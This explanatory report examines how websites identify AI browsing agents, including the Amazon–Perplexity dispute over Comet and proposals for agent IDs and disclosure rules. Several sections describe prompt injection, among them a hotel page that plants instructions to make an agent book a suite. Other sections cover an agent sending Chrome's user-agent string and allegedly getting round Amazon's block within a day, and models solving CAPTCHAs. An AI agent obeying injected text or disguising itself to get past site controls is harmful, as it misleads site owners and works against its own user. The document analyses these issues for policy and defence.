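# Identifying and Fingerprinting AI Agents on the Open Web

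## How a website sees its visitors, and what AI agents change

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to browse websites and act on them for a user. It can search a shop, compare prices, fill in a form and pay. OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity, Google and Meta have each built one. Website owners have long sorted their traffic into people, whom they mostly want, and bots, which they tolerate or block. Agents don't fit well into either group, because they are software acting at the request of a person who may be waiting for the result.

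An agent can identify itself, for instance by sending its name with each request. If it does not, the site can still try to recognise it by its fingerprint, a set of traits the site can observe without the agent's cooperation. Both methods depend on the information a website receives during an ordinary visit.

### What one page request reveals

When a person opens a shop's page for a kettle, the browser contacts the shop's server, and the server receives an IP address, the number it must send its reply to. The address usually shows whether the visitor is using a home internet provider, a mobile carrier, or a data centre that rents out machines. Visitors can route their traffic through someone else's machine and show that machine's address instead, but the server always needs some address to reply to.

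Next the two computers set up an encrypted connection. The browser's opening message, the Client Hello, travels unencrypted and lists the encryption methods and protocol versions that the browser supports. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) explains that the content and order of that list depend on the software that wrote it, so the message often points to a particular program, even if that program later claims to be a different one.

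The browser then requests the page, sending short lines of text called headers. One of them is the user-agent string, in which a browser or bot identifies itself. The string for OpenAI's training crawler, for example, contains "GPTBot/1.4" and a link to a page about the crawler. Nothing in the exchange verifies this line, and a ten-line script can send the same string as Chrome. Another header returns any cookies that the site set earlier. When a customer logs in to a shop, the site generates a unique string, which the browser stores as a cookie and sends back with every later request. This lets the shop recognize the customer without asking for the password again.

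The page then arrives, usually with scripts that run inside the browser. These can read the screen resolution, the installed fonts and plugins, and the software versions. They can also time keystrokes and record how the mouse moves and the page scrolls. The simplest bots fetch the page's code without running its scripts, so the site gets none of this data from them, but a bot that drives a real browser does run the scripts.

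### robots.txt

The oldest tool for managing bots is robots.txt, a text file that a site owner places at a fixed address. Martijn Koster devised it in 1994, and *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, standardized it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets the internet's technical rules. Each group of lines in the file starts with a crawler's name and lists the paths that crawler may or may not visit. A group headed by an asterisk covers every crawler the file does not name.

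A crawler that follows the standard downloads this file, finds the group of rules that matches its name, and applies the most specific rule to each address it wants to visit. The crawler's code applies the rules; the server doesn't enforce them, and will send a "disallowed" page to any program that requests it. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". They advise owners who need to control access to use something like a password, and warn that listing a path in robots.txt makes the path public.

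Owners can also configure the server to refuse certain user-agent strings or IP addresses. This blocks bots that keep the same string and address, but Fayolle and colleagues note that bots can easily change both.

### Four types of AI bot

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) divides AI bots by purpose. Training crawlers collect pages that companies use to train their models. Search crawlers index pages so that chatbots can find and cite them later. On-demand fetchers retrieve a page when a user asks a question that needs it. Browsing agents use a real browser to open pages, click, type and buy things.

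OpenAI publishes separate names and IP address lists for its two crawlers, GPTBot (training) and OAI-SearchBot (search), and for its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, which retrieves pages on demand. A newspaper can therefore refuse GPTBot and still appear in ChatGPT's search results.

The companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies when a user prompts the visit. OpenAI's documentation says the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts those visits. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that in December 2025 the company removed the language that had committed ChatGPT-User to robots.txt. Google likewise states that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file, including Google-Agent, the name under which agents on Google's own servers browse. Anthropic says that its bots honour robots.txt, and Search Engine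 Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs* reports that site owners can block its fetcher, Claude-User. The robots.txt standard does not settle the matter. It addresses "crawlers" and gives as its example a search engine that follows links from page to page, which is not much like a program that loads one page because somebody asked for it.

Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from unwanted traffic, groups fetchers and browsing agents together. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker, July 2026) announced three categories of bots, Search, Agent and Training, and put both ChatGPT-User and "Gemini or Claude driving Chrome" under Agent. Starting 15 September, Cloudflare planned to block Training and Agent bots by default on pages with advertisements, for websites new to its service. This rule can only catch agents that Cloudflare recognises. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your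 website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that controls based on bot names miss any agent that uses a regular browser without giving a bot name.

### How much traffic is automated

The best-known figure comes from Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who announced in June 2026 that bots now made 57.5% of requests, according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026). This figure doesn't cover all internet traffic. Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview*, the company's public statistics page, defines its headline measure as the share of requests for HTML pages, excluding their images, scripts and other files. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) used Radar's data for all requests and put the bot share at 35.49% for July to September 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier. The two numbers are compatible because a person's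 browser typically fetches dozens of files with each page, while many crawlers fetch only the HTML, so people account for a larger share when every file is counted.

More than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, so Cloudflare's view of the web is large but incomplete. The security firm Imperva, part of Thales, measures traffic to the sites and applications it defends, where attacks concentrate. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* put the automated share of that traffic at more than 53% in 2025, up from 51% the year before.

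Browsing agents account for very little of this traffic. HUMAN Security, another bot-detection firm, analysed more than a quadrillion interactions from 2025 and attributed 68% of AI-driven traffic to training crawlers. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) says that, in the firm's data, agents remained "a tiny percentage of the total". The most recent count is from DataDome, a competitor that uses "AI agent" for crawlers too. Pogorelec reports that DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion AI agent requests in the third quarter of 2026, half of them from two Meta crawlers. Browsing agents made 58.2 million requests in September. Three months at that rate would be less than 1% of the quarter's total.

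But the figure is growing fast. It was 12.5 million in August, and much of the rise since then came from Muse, a personal agent that Meta made fully available on 22 September. In a sample of Muse's traffic, 8.9% of requests went to logins, payments, shopping carts, forms and similar pages, where one visit can matter more to a site than many crawled articles.

All of these firms sell bot protection, and they can count only the bots they recognise, so an undeclared agent that passes for a person is counted as human. The figures can also change when a firm reclassifies traffic. TechnologyChecker found that Radar's bot share jumped by about two points on 24 September, on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and suspects that Cloudflare changed what it labels as automated.

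### How an agent works

A browsing agent has two main parts: a language model and a harness, the program that turns the model's decisions into clicks, keystrokes and page loads. If a user wants a kettle for under $40, for example, the harness opens the shop's page and sends the model the page's code, a screenshot with labels on the buttons and fields, or both, depending on the harness. The model chooses one action, such as typing "kettle" into the search box, and returns it as a structured command. The harness carries out the command through browser-control software and sends the model the new state of the page. This cycle repeats until the model judges the task complete. Wang and colleagues tested seven agents on booking a flight, shopping and writing a forum post. All seven completed all three tasks, typically within three minutes.

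The shop's server receives requests from a browser, not from the model itself. The shop's chances of noticing anything unusual depend heavily on where that browser runs.

A cloud agent uses a browser on its provider's servers. Muse, for example, runs in a virtual machine that Meta sets aside for each user, and 99.3% of the sampled requests came from cloud and content-delivery networks. Google-Agent identifies itself with its own user-agent string and a published range of addresses. If a cloud agent doesn't identify itself, the shop still sees a data-centre address, which few human shoppers have. A cloud agent also starts without the user's cookies, so the user has to log in again in the remote browser before the agent can act on an account.

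A local agent runs in a browser on the user's own machine. The most closely documented example is Comet, the browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, because Amazon has sued over it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that supports Perplexity in the case, describes three components in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The first is a conventional browser on the user's computer. The second is an assistant inside that browser, which reads the displayed page and automates actions on it. The third is Perplexity's servers, which receive the user's instructions and some information about the page, then determine what to do next. According to the brief, only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. It stores the password and login cookie on the user's device and sends the cookie back to Amazon just as Chrome or Firefox would. Amazon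 instead emphasizes the role of Perplexity's servers, alleging that Comet sends them information from Amazon's pages.

This arrangement is close to the worst case for the older bot signals. The IP address belongs to the user's home or office. The user-agent string is often the generic one for Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome and many agents are built. The cookie is valid because the user logged in. If the user takes over halfway through an order, none of the three changes. Wang and colleagues conclude that the IP address and user-agent string cannot distinguish such an agent from a person, and blocking the address would also lock out the user. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop bots, help less than they used to because the model can often solve them. The remaining candidate signals are subtler traits of the browser and its behaviour on the page.

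### Five answers to "who is this?"

People who argue about identifying agents often mean different things by it. A site might want to know any of the following.

| Level | The question | Where a site might find an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Which agent is it: Comet, Muse, Claude for Chrome? | User-agent string, or a fingerprint |
| Model | Which language model makes the decisions? | Usually nowhere in the request |
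| Operator | Which company or person runs the agent service? | Published IP addresses, or a signed request |
| User account | Which of the site's accounts is it using? | Login cookie |
| Person | Which human being gave the instructions? | Account records, or the internet provider's records |

A website that can identify a visitor at one level often can't at the next. When a local agent is logged in, the shop knows exactly which account is acting but can't see that an agent is involved. When a declared cloud agent has not logged in, the shop knows the product and the operator but nothing about the customer. A provider can also replace the model behind its agent without changing anything a website receives.

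Identifying a bot's operator is harder than it seems. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that providers share and reassign IP addresses, so lists of them go stale. Web Bot Auth, a protocol now in draft at the IETF, has bots sign their requests instead. It is also increasingly common for one company to build a bot and another to run it. Lee and Becker observe that a platform such as Cloudflare's hosts automations for thousands of operators, from large enterprises to unknown developers, and that trusting the platform is no reason to trust all of its customers. They propose a header in which an intermediary names the party it is acting for.

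### Three views

Some people think agents should have to identify themselves, so that site owners can decide which to admit and can complain to someone when an agent does damage. Others think an agent that follows its user's instructions is simply that user's browser, and should not have to identify itself any more than Firefox does. A third group thinks sites mostly need assurance about conduct, for instance that a visitor is keeping within a usage limit. An anonymous credential, a token that proves such a fact without showing who holds it, could provide that assurance. Lee and Becker want bots to declare themselves, but they too concede that "small sources of traffic need privacy".

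Evidence can address much of the disagreement. A duty to declare agents is enforceable if websites can reliably recognise undeclared ones; otherwise, mainly honest people will comply. Other relevant questions are what a signed request proves, whether agents that identify themselves get better or worse treatment for it, and how much identification reveals about the people behind them. The last question is whether holding someone responsible for an agent's actions requires tracing the agent, and if so, to which of the five levels.

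## The case for requiring agents to identify themselves

Amazon has made the best-known case for disclosure, in a dispute with Perplexity that goes back to November 2024. At the time, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' Amazon orders through a few accounts that Perplexity managed. Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, wrote on Amazon's behalf that this could make returns hard for customers. Perplexity agreed to stop, but in July 2025 it released Comet, whose agent shops from the customer's own account.

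Amazon says that Perplexity's Comet agent sent the same user-agent string as Google Chrome. It also says that it found a way to block the agent in August, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got round the block. The appeal court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), notes that the companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string at that point.

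Kaba demanded that Perplexity stop presenting Comet as Chrome, identify its agents whenever they operate in the store, and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Amazon made the same demands in public, saying that apps which buy from other businesses for customers should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate". It compared Comet to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal openly with restaurants and airlines. The comparison fits Buy with Pro, where Perplexity placed the orders, better than it fits Comet, where the customer's own browser places them.

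### Amazon's reasons

Amazon's main argument on behalf of its customers is about security. A language model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from other text it reads, so an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or product photo that the agent may obey, which is called prompt injection. A hijacked agent could order goods for the attacker or post fake reviews. If Amazon knew which sessions involved an agent, it could, for example, ask the customer to confirm an unusual order or refuse a version of the agent with a known flaw. Kaba argues that concealment interferes with this kind of risk management.

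Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla engineer, accepts that these attacks are possible but finds them no worse than the security holes in ordinary browsers, and doubts that they explain the lawsuit. There is also little evidence of danger to Amazon's customers. Smith observes that only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon's. So the security argument gives Amazon a reason to want the information but doesn't show that Comet has harmed anyone.

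The advertising argument is stronger because it applies even when the agent works perfectly. Advertisers pay Amazon to show their ads to people. When an agent loads a page with ads, Amazon has to "detect and filter out these non-human impressions before billing advertisers", according to its complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon can easily exclude visits from an agent that identifies itself. Amazon says its engineers had to spend significant time searching network traffic and browser data for traits that distinguished Comet from ordinary customers. It claims total damages "well in excess of $260,000".

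Amazon also has an interest in protecting its advertising revenue, which was $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Disclosure alone would not protect it, because an agent can ignore sponsored products whether or not it identifies itself. Perplexity says the real purpose of the lawsuit is to protect this revenue. Amazon says its concern is that the agent makes shopping worse. Kaba writes that Comet may not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it doesn't offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. An agent that identified itself could make the same mistakes, but Amazon would know whom to talk to about them. Kaba says such dialogue is impossible without transparency.

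These arguments rest on a claim about property. In its complaint, Amazon asserts a "right to know and control who is accessing its private servers". Knowing and controlling are different, and Amazon has not been consistent about which it wants. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Kaba's letter left Comet free to keep using the store if it did so openly and followed Amazon's conditions. Yet in its public statement, Amazon says it repeatedly asked Perplexity to remove Amazon from Comet altogether. An agent maker reading both could reasonably conclude that identifying its agent would get it blocked.

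Amazon's claim under computer-crime law has so far failed on appeal. Amazon asked the judges to reconsider, arguing that agents may do unintended damage that site owners are "entitled, and best positioned, to guard against", MLex (2026) reports. The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### Publishers, shops and airlines

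Two publishers' groups, the News/Media Alliance and Digital Content Next, filed briefs supporting Amazon in the appeal. The Software & Information Industry Association also backed Amazon, urging the court to uphold the order against Perplexity, according to a notice collected in Ground News' *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity*. The National Retail Federation and Airlines for America filed briefs too, but the opinion lists them without recording which side either took. Shops in general may not share Amazon's position. PPC Land cites Chris Jones of PSE Consulting, who found in 2025 that almost all the merchants he spoke to were "very keen" to work with agents.

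News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents more than 2,200 American publishers, makes the fullest argument from consent. Its central premise is that "effective authorization depends on accurate identification". When a newspaper gives a subscriber a password, it is agreeing to serve a human reader. It expects that reader to see advertisements and perhaps buy a product through a link that earns the paper a commission. Registration pages also let it learn which articles turn visitors into subscribers. If software uses the password while posing as the reader, the Alliance argues, the newspaper has not consented to that access. The user's permission is not enough, because the right to grant access belongs to the site. If the site has refused access, a user may use an outside company's bot only if that company has an agreement with the site.

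The Alliance wants a rule that applies only at a login page or paywall, after the site has told the operator that agents must identify themselves or stay out. It accepts that visiting the public parts of a website does not in itself break the federal computer-crime law, and it defends journalists who scrape public pages.

Digital Content Next, whose members include the New York Times, the BBC's commercial arm and Fox News, adds that an agent with one subscriber's login could extract everything that subscriber can read and repackage it for others. PPC Land's *Why major publishers are backing Amazon against Perplexity's AI spoofing* (2026) describes the evidence in the group's brief. Salon, an online magazine, lost an advertiser over concerns about non-human visits. The measurement firm DoubleVerify found that one broad class of such visits rose by 86% year on year in the second half of 2024,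 and it attributed 16% of the ad views from known bots to AI scrapers. These figures show that automated traffic costs publishers money. They are weak evidence about disguised browsing agents, because they predate Comet and the 16% covers only bots that DoubleVerify could already recognise.

The group also answers the claim that disclosure is impractical. Amazon's own agent, "Buy for Me", shops on other companies' websites and identifies itself as an AI agent. However, it doesn't log in with the user's password, so it shows that an agent can identify itself, but not what happens when such an agent tries to enter a customer's account.

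### What an agent ID would contain

AI governance researchers took up identification out of a different concern, that agents could do damage and nobody could find out who was responsible. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, examines three ways to learn who uses agents, where, and for what: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier shows the other party that an agent is involved, and which one. Chan and colleagues suggested that it could come with details about the underlying system, the particular copy running, and the people and companies behind the agent.

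*IDs for AI Systems*, which Chan published later that year with a partly different group, developed the idea. It proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an ID that also provides access to information about the wider system. The proposal is modeled on aviation, where each Boeing 747 has its own registration and anyone investigating one aircraft can also look up what is known about the others. Parties dealing with an AI system could use its ID to check whether it had a safety certificate, learn whom to contact to shut it down, or tell an investigator where to start.

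Suppose an agent gets stuck in a loop and keeps booking and cancelling rooms at a hotel. The hotel can suspend the account, but if the agent looks like Chrome, the hotel may never learn that software caused the problem. If the agent had an ID, the hotel could contact its operator, which could stop that instance and check its logs. Other hotels could check whether the same version had caused them problems. The hotel would not need the customer's name. The operator could keep the record of which customer was using the instance and disclose it only to someone with a legal right to it.

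An ID would help less against prompt injection. A hijacked agent's ID would still be valid, and it would only help find other affected orders afterwards. The scheme also doesn't work well for a person who runs a free model on their own computer, because that person is the operator and there is no company to issue the ID or answer calls about the agent.

Chan and colleagues thought IDs were most warranted for AI systems that could have a large effect on the world, such as those that make financial transactions or interact with real people. By that reasoning, the case for requiring an ID is strong for an agent making a purchase and fairly weak for one that is only comparing products.

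Later proposals cover the people behind the agent in more detail. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) treats IDs as one part of a larger system that would also tie agents to legal identities, certify their properties, collect incident reports and allow people to undo an agent's actions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending the protocols behind "log in with Google" buttons. The user would issue a token that names the agent and limits what it may do, such as spending up to $40, and the shop could verify the token before accepting an order. The token would prove that the user had consented, but the shop would still decide whether to deal with the agent.

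Two nonprofits, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, asked for much less in a brief supporting Amazon. According to Koetsier's *AI Agents And Identity*, they argued that agents should have to identify themselves as non-human because agents are autonomous, fast and sometimes unpredictable. Amazon could use such a label to correct its advertising counts, but it would not help the hotel find the operator.

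### What disclosure law already requires

California and the European Union both require some AI systems to disclose that they are AI. Legislators wrote these laws to protect people from being fooled by a machine, which is a different problem from a server receiving an unlabelled request.

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to interact online with a person in the state with the intent to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The law applies only if the purpose is also to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

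Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is broader, because it doesn't depend on an intent to deceive. Companies that provide AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" must design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Under the Act, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, but within Article 50 it proposed extra time only for the separate duty to mark AI-generated content.

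Neither law seems to cover an agent that opens a shop's page, puts a kettle in the basket and pays, because the agent exchanges data with a server and no person on the other side forms a belief about who is there. California's law also defines a bot as an automated account whose actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". A customer's own Amazon account hardly fits that definition if an agent uses it only occasionally.

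When an agent haggles with a marketplace seller or argues with a customer service employee, Article 50 may require its provider to make sure that person knows they are dealing with AI. The provider could argue that it built a browsing tool and never intended it for conversation. California's law would apply only if someone used the agent to deceive the seller in the way the law describes. An agent that asks about shipping without mentioning that it is software probably doesn't violate that law.

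For ordinary visits, then, a duty to identify has to come from new legislation or from the site's own terms. Amazon's Conditions of Use already require agents to be transparent, and in March 2026 it added an Agent Policy with the same requirement to its seller agreement, as PPC Land reports. Smith writes that the court's ruling does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. Those terms bind the customers who accepted them, but it is a separate question whether they also bind the company that makes the agent.

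### Agents that won't comply

Supporters can argue that an identification rule is useful even if fraudsters ignore it and only harmless agents comply, because sites can then treat the remaining automated traffic more strictly. One commentator in PYMNTS's *Perplexity’s Agents Crash Amazon’s Gate and Spark a Legal Showdown* expects merchants to do roughly that, and to block agents that don't identify themselves.

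The reply has some force, but it depends on how well the site can detect undeclared agents. Number plates work partly because the police can see when a car has none, whereas an undeclared agent looks to the site like a human customer.

Requiring agents to identify themselves helps a site far more if its detection software rarely mistakes people for agents. Suppose a shop's website receives a million visits: 990,000 from people, 9,000 from honest agents and 1,000 from hostile ones. Its software catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. If no agent declares itself, the software flags 9,900 people, 8,100 honest agents and 900 hostile ones, so fewer than 5% of the flagged visits are hostile. If every honest agent declares itself, the shop can exclude those 8,100 visits, and the hostile share rises to about 8%. Blocking every remaining flagged visit would still be a mistake eleven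 times out of twelve. If the software wrongly flags only 0.1% of people, declaration raises the hostile share from 9% to 48%.

The reply also depends on honest agents identifying themselves, which they have little reason to do if sites then block them. The same PYMNTS commentator expects merchants to block agents that seem to come between a brand and its customers, and identifying itself would not protect an agent from that. A hostile agent could also copy a respectable agent's name, so the label has to be hard to forge.

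A legal duty can do some good even where detection is poor, because a site that discovers the concealment later would have grounds for a claim. News/Media Alliance wants courts to treat misidentification at a login page, against an express requirement, as unauthorised access in its own right. That threat is a substantial deterrent to a company with investors, a known address and a product to sell, though it has little effect on an anonymous fraudster abroad.

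## The case for treating a user's agent as the user's browser

Perplexity's answer to Amazon is that Comet is a browser and the customer is the one shopping. When somebody opens Amazon in Safari, Apple hasn't visited Amazon, and Perplexity told the appeal court that the same is true of Comet, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*. On this view, Amazon is dealing with its own customer, who has logged in with a valid password through software Amazon dislikes, so there is no second visitor to identify.

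Perplexity adds that no law requires it to send any particular user-agent string. According to PPC Land (2026), Perplexity also claims that Comet's string is much the same as those of Edge, Brave and Opera, and that Amazon wanted a different one so that it could block the assistant.

Civil-liberties groups backed Perplexity in two briefs filed on 8 April 2026. EFF wrote one with Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and three smaller organisations. The ACLU wrote the other, *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), with Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. Both address whether Comet breaks computer-crime law, which is a narrower question than whether agents should have to identify themselves. A legislature could decide that using an undeclared agent is no crime and still require agents to identify themselves. Mozilla's *Anti-hacking laws should not be used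 to lock up the open internet* accepts that agents raise "many challenging legal and policy questions" and objects only to settling them with an anti-hacking law. Each argument in the briefs therefore needs a further step before it counts against a duty to identify, and that step is easier to justify for some arguments than for others.

### A browser works for its user

Engineers call a browser a "user agent", which is where the user-agent string gets its name. Educated Guesswork takes the term literally to mean that the browser's job is to act for its user, even when the site's owner would prefer otherwise. It can block ads, translate the page or change the colours without the site's permission. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, tells designers to put users' needs first in any trade-off.

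Sites used the user-agent string to switch off features for browsers they didn't recognise, so browser makers copied one another's names into their own strings to get the working version of the page. Chrome's string still contains the words Mozilla, AppleWebKit and Safari. Vivaldi, a small browser built on the same code as Chrome, mostly sends Chrome's string. Like other small browsers, Comet also sent Chrome's string.

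This history excuses a browser that hides its brand, but Amazon's complaint is that software was doing the shopping. Ordinary browsers never had to disclose whether a person or software was in control, because a person was nearly always present. The closest precedent is the ad blocker, whose user is present but never sees the ads. Educated Guesswork asks what would stop a site from banning ad blockers in its terms and then suing Brave, a browser with a built-in blocker, for failing to identify itself. Those who want agents labelled for the sake of advertisers can reply that an ad blocker usually stops the browser from requesting the ad, whereas an agent that loads the whole page can cause an advertiser to be charged for an ad nobody saw.

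### A label makes blocking easy

If Comet's agent sent its own name with every request, a shop could block it with one line in its settings. Customers could then visit only with tools the shop approved of. EFF calls this "veto power" over how people use public information, and cites an example that predates the current agents. In 2020, Facebook used anti-hacking laws to threaten the developers of the Friendly Social Browser because their product changed how Facebook looked to its users.

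Amazon's treatment of Muse, Meta's agent, lends the worry some support. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse in September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. A label would resolve Amazon's complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself, but not its complaint that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages.

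Sites already have the right to refuse any visitor they recognise, and a labelling duty would also require the tool to help them refuse it. Objecting to that requirement is a more modest version of the veto argument, and it is easier to defend than the claim that sites must let every tool in.

The veto matters most when the site has its own agent. Amazon's assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon, while Comet can compare them with other shops' products. Rufus had more than 300 million users in 2025 and generated nearly $12 billion a year in extra sales, according to PPC Land. Shopping sites also earn money from product placement and upselling, and *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes losing the shopping interface to AI companies as an "existential threat" to some sites. Amazon therefore has a commercial reason to keep Comet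 out. The appeal court agreed that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

Airlines give some idea of the possible cost. Southwest and others have used computer-crime law against services that compare fares. EFF cites a 2021 article by the legal scholar Charles Duan, which estimated that weakening those services cost travellers $7.3 billion a year, with some fares more than 20% higher. The estimate doesn't measure how often a label would lead to such losses, and a shop may welcome a comparison service that brings it customers.

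Perplexity also accuses Amazon of hypocrisy, because Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent lists goods from independent shops without their permission and even listed Perplexity's own merchandise. This accusation is about consent, though, and Amazon has been consistent about labelling agents, since Buy for Me identifies itself.

### Researchers and disabled users

Some research works only if the site can't tell that it is happening. In 2016, ProPublica wrote a program that posed as an Amazon customer without a Prime subscription and collected product pages. ProPublica found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. If the program had identified itself, Amazon could have shown it a different ranking. In another study, researchers used automated browsers to send booking inquiries to Airbnb hosts and found that guests with distinctively African American names were 16% less likely to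 be accepted than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names. Hosts would be unlikely to have answered normally if they had known the inquiries came from a program.

The ACLU focuses on the fear of lawsuits. New York University's Ad Observatory gave volunteers a browser extension for sharing the political ads Facebook showed them, and Meta threatened the project with legal action. The ACLU argues that a service acting with a user's consent "stands in the user's shoes". It also cites a survey of 167 academics and researchers, which found that more than 100 studies of X had stalled, changed course or ended. Over half of those interviewed said they feared a lawsuit from the company. A duty to label agents would give companies another ground for such threats, though the survey didn't ask about labeling.

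News companies dispute that Perplexity's side speaks for journalism. Digital Content Next told the court that a ruling for Amazon "will advance, not harm, journalism", as MediaPost's *News Industry At Odds With Free Speech Advocates Over Amazon's Perplexity Ban* reports. News companies are defending the money that pays for reporting, while Perplexity's supporters are defending the tools that reporters use, and a law could protect both. The Knight Institute has itself proposed that Congress create a safe harbour for public-interest research that respects privacy. Such an exemption would address most of the research argument without leaving every shopping agent unlabelled.

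EFF also warns that if sites could forbid any tool that alters their pages, they could forbid screen readers and password managers. The ACLU's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* adds translation tools, dark mode and pop-up blockers. A rule about agents could exempt all of these fairly easily, because none of them decides what to buy or which form to submit. The harder case is a customer who can't use a mouse and asks an agent to work through a checkout page. The agent is then that customer's assistive technology, so a shop that refuses labelled agents also turns the customer away.

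### Who chooses, and whose machine asks

How far the browser analogy stretches depends on who decides what to do on the page and whose machine sends the request.

| Tool | Who chooses the action? | Whose machine makes the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Form autofill | The user, who has already picked the product and presses "buy" | The user's |
| Screen reader | The user, after hearing the page read aloud | The user's |
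| Local shopping agent | The model chooses each click; the user sets the goal and may approve the purchase | The user's |
| Cloud agent running unattended | The model, following an instruction the user gave earlier | The provider's |

*Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) recounts Perplexity's argument that Safari can autofill a customer's address and card details at checkout without Apple becoming the shopper. Amazon's own expert conceded that Comet resembles Safari in where its requests come from. But autofill runs after the customer has chosen a product, whereas someone who tells Comet to find a good kettle for under $40 leaves the choice to a model. Perplexity narrows this gap by requiring customers to authorise purchases by hand. An agent that searches, fills the basket and then waits for approval is much closer to a browser than one that pays by itself.

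Prompt injection can hijack an agent but not a screen reader. Educated Guesswork describes a hypothetical hotel that adds "I've changed my mind about the cheapest room" to its page, followed by a request for a suite. A screen reader would just read this aloud, but an agent might book the suite. The hotel could also cheat a human guest by lying about its prices, but on a booking site with many owners, one owner could use prompt injection to steer an agent away from all the others.

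The vendor's role complicates the case further. Amazon's lawyer told the appeal court that the shopping stops if you cut the connection to Perplexity, so the user can't be acting alone. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity runs the model on its own servers for commercial reasons. It could ship a weaker model that ran on the customer's laptop, and Amazon would probably be no happier. But the post adds that a vendor can update an agent remotely, and so control much of what it does even when every part of it runs on the laptop. A vendor could also send commands that no user had asked for, using the customer's browser and login to fetch pages for itself, and the shop would still see requests from the customer's computer. The post doesn't accuse Perplexity of this.

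The analogy therefore assumes that the vendor is loyal to the user. Perplexity says it receives only what the customer could see on the screen, uses it to carry out the task and sometimes to find software errors, and deletes it within 30 days. However, Constantin reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint in September 2026 alleging that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what it had told the appeal court. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) describes a separate suit over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works. Both remain allegations. A privacy fault alone wouldn't invalidate the comparison, since ordinary browsers have those too, but proof that Perplexity had used customers' sessions for its own purposes would be far more damaging.

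The comparison is weakest for a cloud agent. A user could tell the agent to buy a kettle when the price drops and be asleep when the agent buys it, which seems more like sending a friend to the shop than opening a browser.

Wu argues that the machine's location, which the appeal court relied on, shouldn't decide the legal question, because providers are moving agents onto their own servers. He would instead ask whose task the agent is carrying out. An agent doing its user's task would inherit the user's right to be on the site, and would lose it once the provider used the visit for a project of its own. This is a sounder test than location, since moving a model from a laptop to a server doesn't change what the user wanted. But it is hard to apply in real time. Wu accepts that the shop never sees the user's instruction, and expects it to examine the traffic and obtain the rest through legal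 discovery, but a server has to decide whether to answer a request long before discovery could happen.

The errand test also doesn't settle whether an agent should identify itself as an agent. A personal assistant who phones a restaurant for the boss is plainly running the boss's errand, and will usually mention being the assistant.

### Speed and scale

Site owners can accept that an agent works for its user and still object that it can browse in ways no person does. Someone shopping for a kettle might open a dozen pages. An agent could open the page for every kettle in the shop, check the prices every ten minutes, and do the same for a million other users. The ACLU says that most automated research involves "no discrete activity that could not be accomplished manually", which is true of each page the agent loads. But the ACLU also defends automated research tools because they are often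 the only way to study platforms at full scale, and that same scale can make a tool costly to a site.

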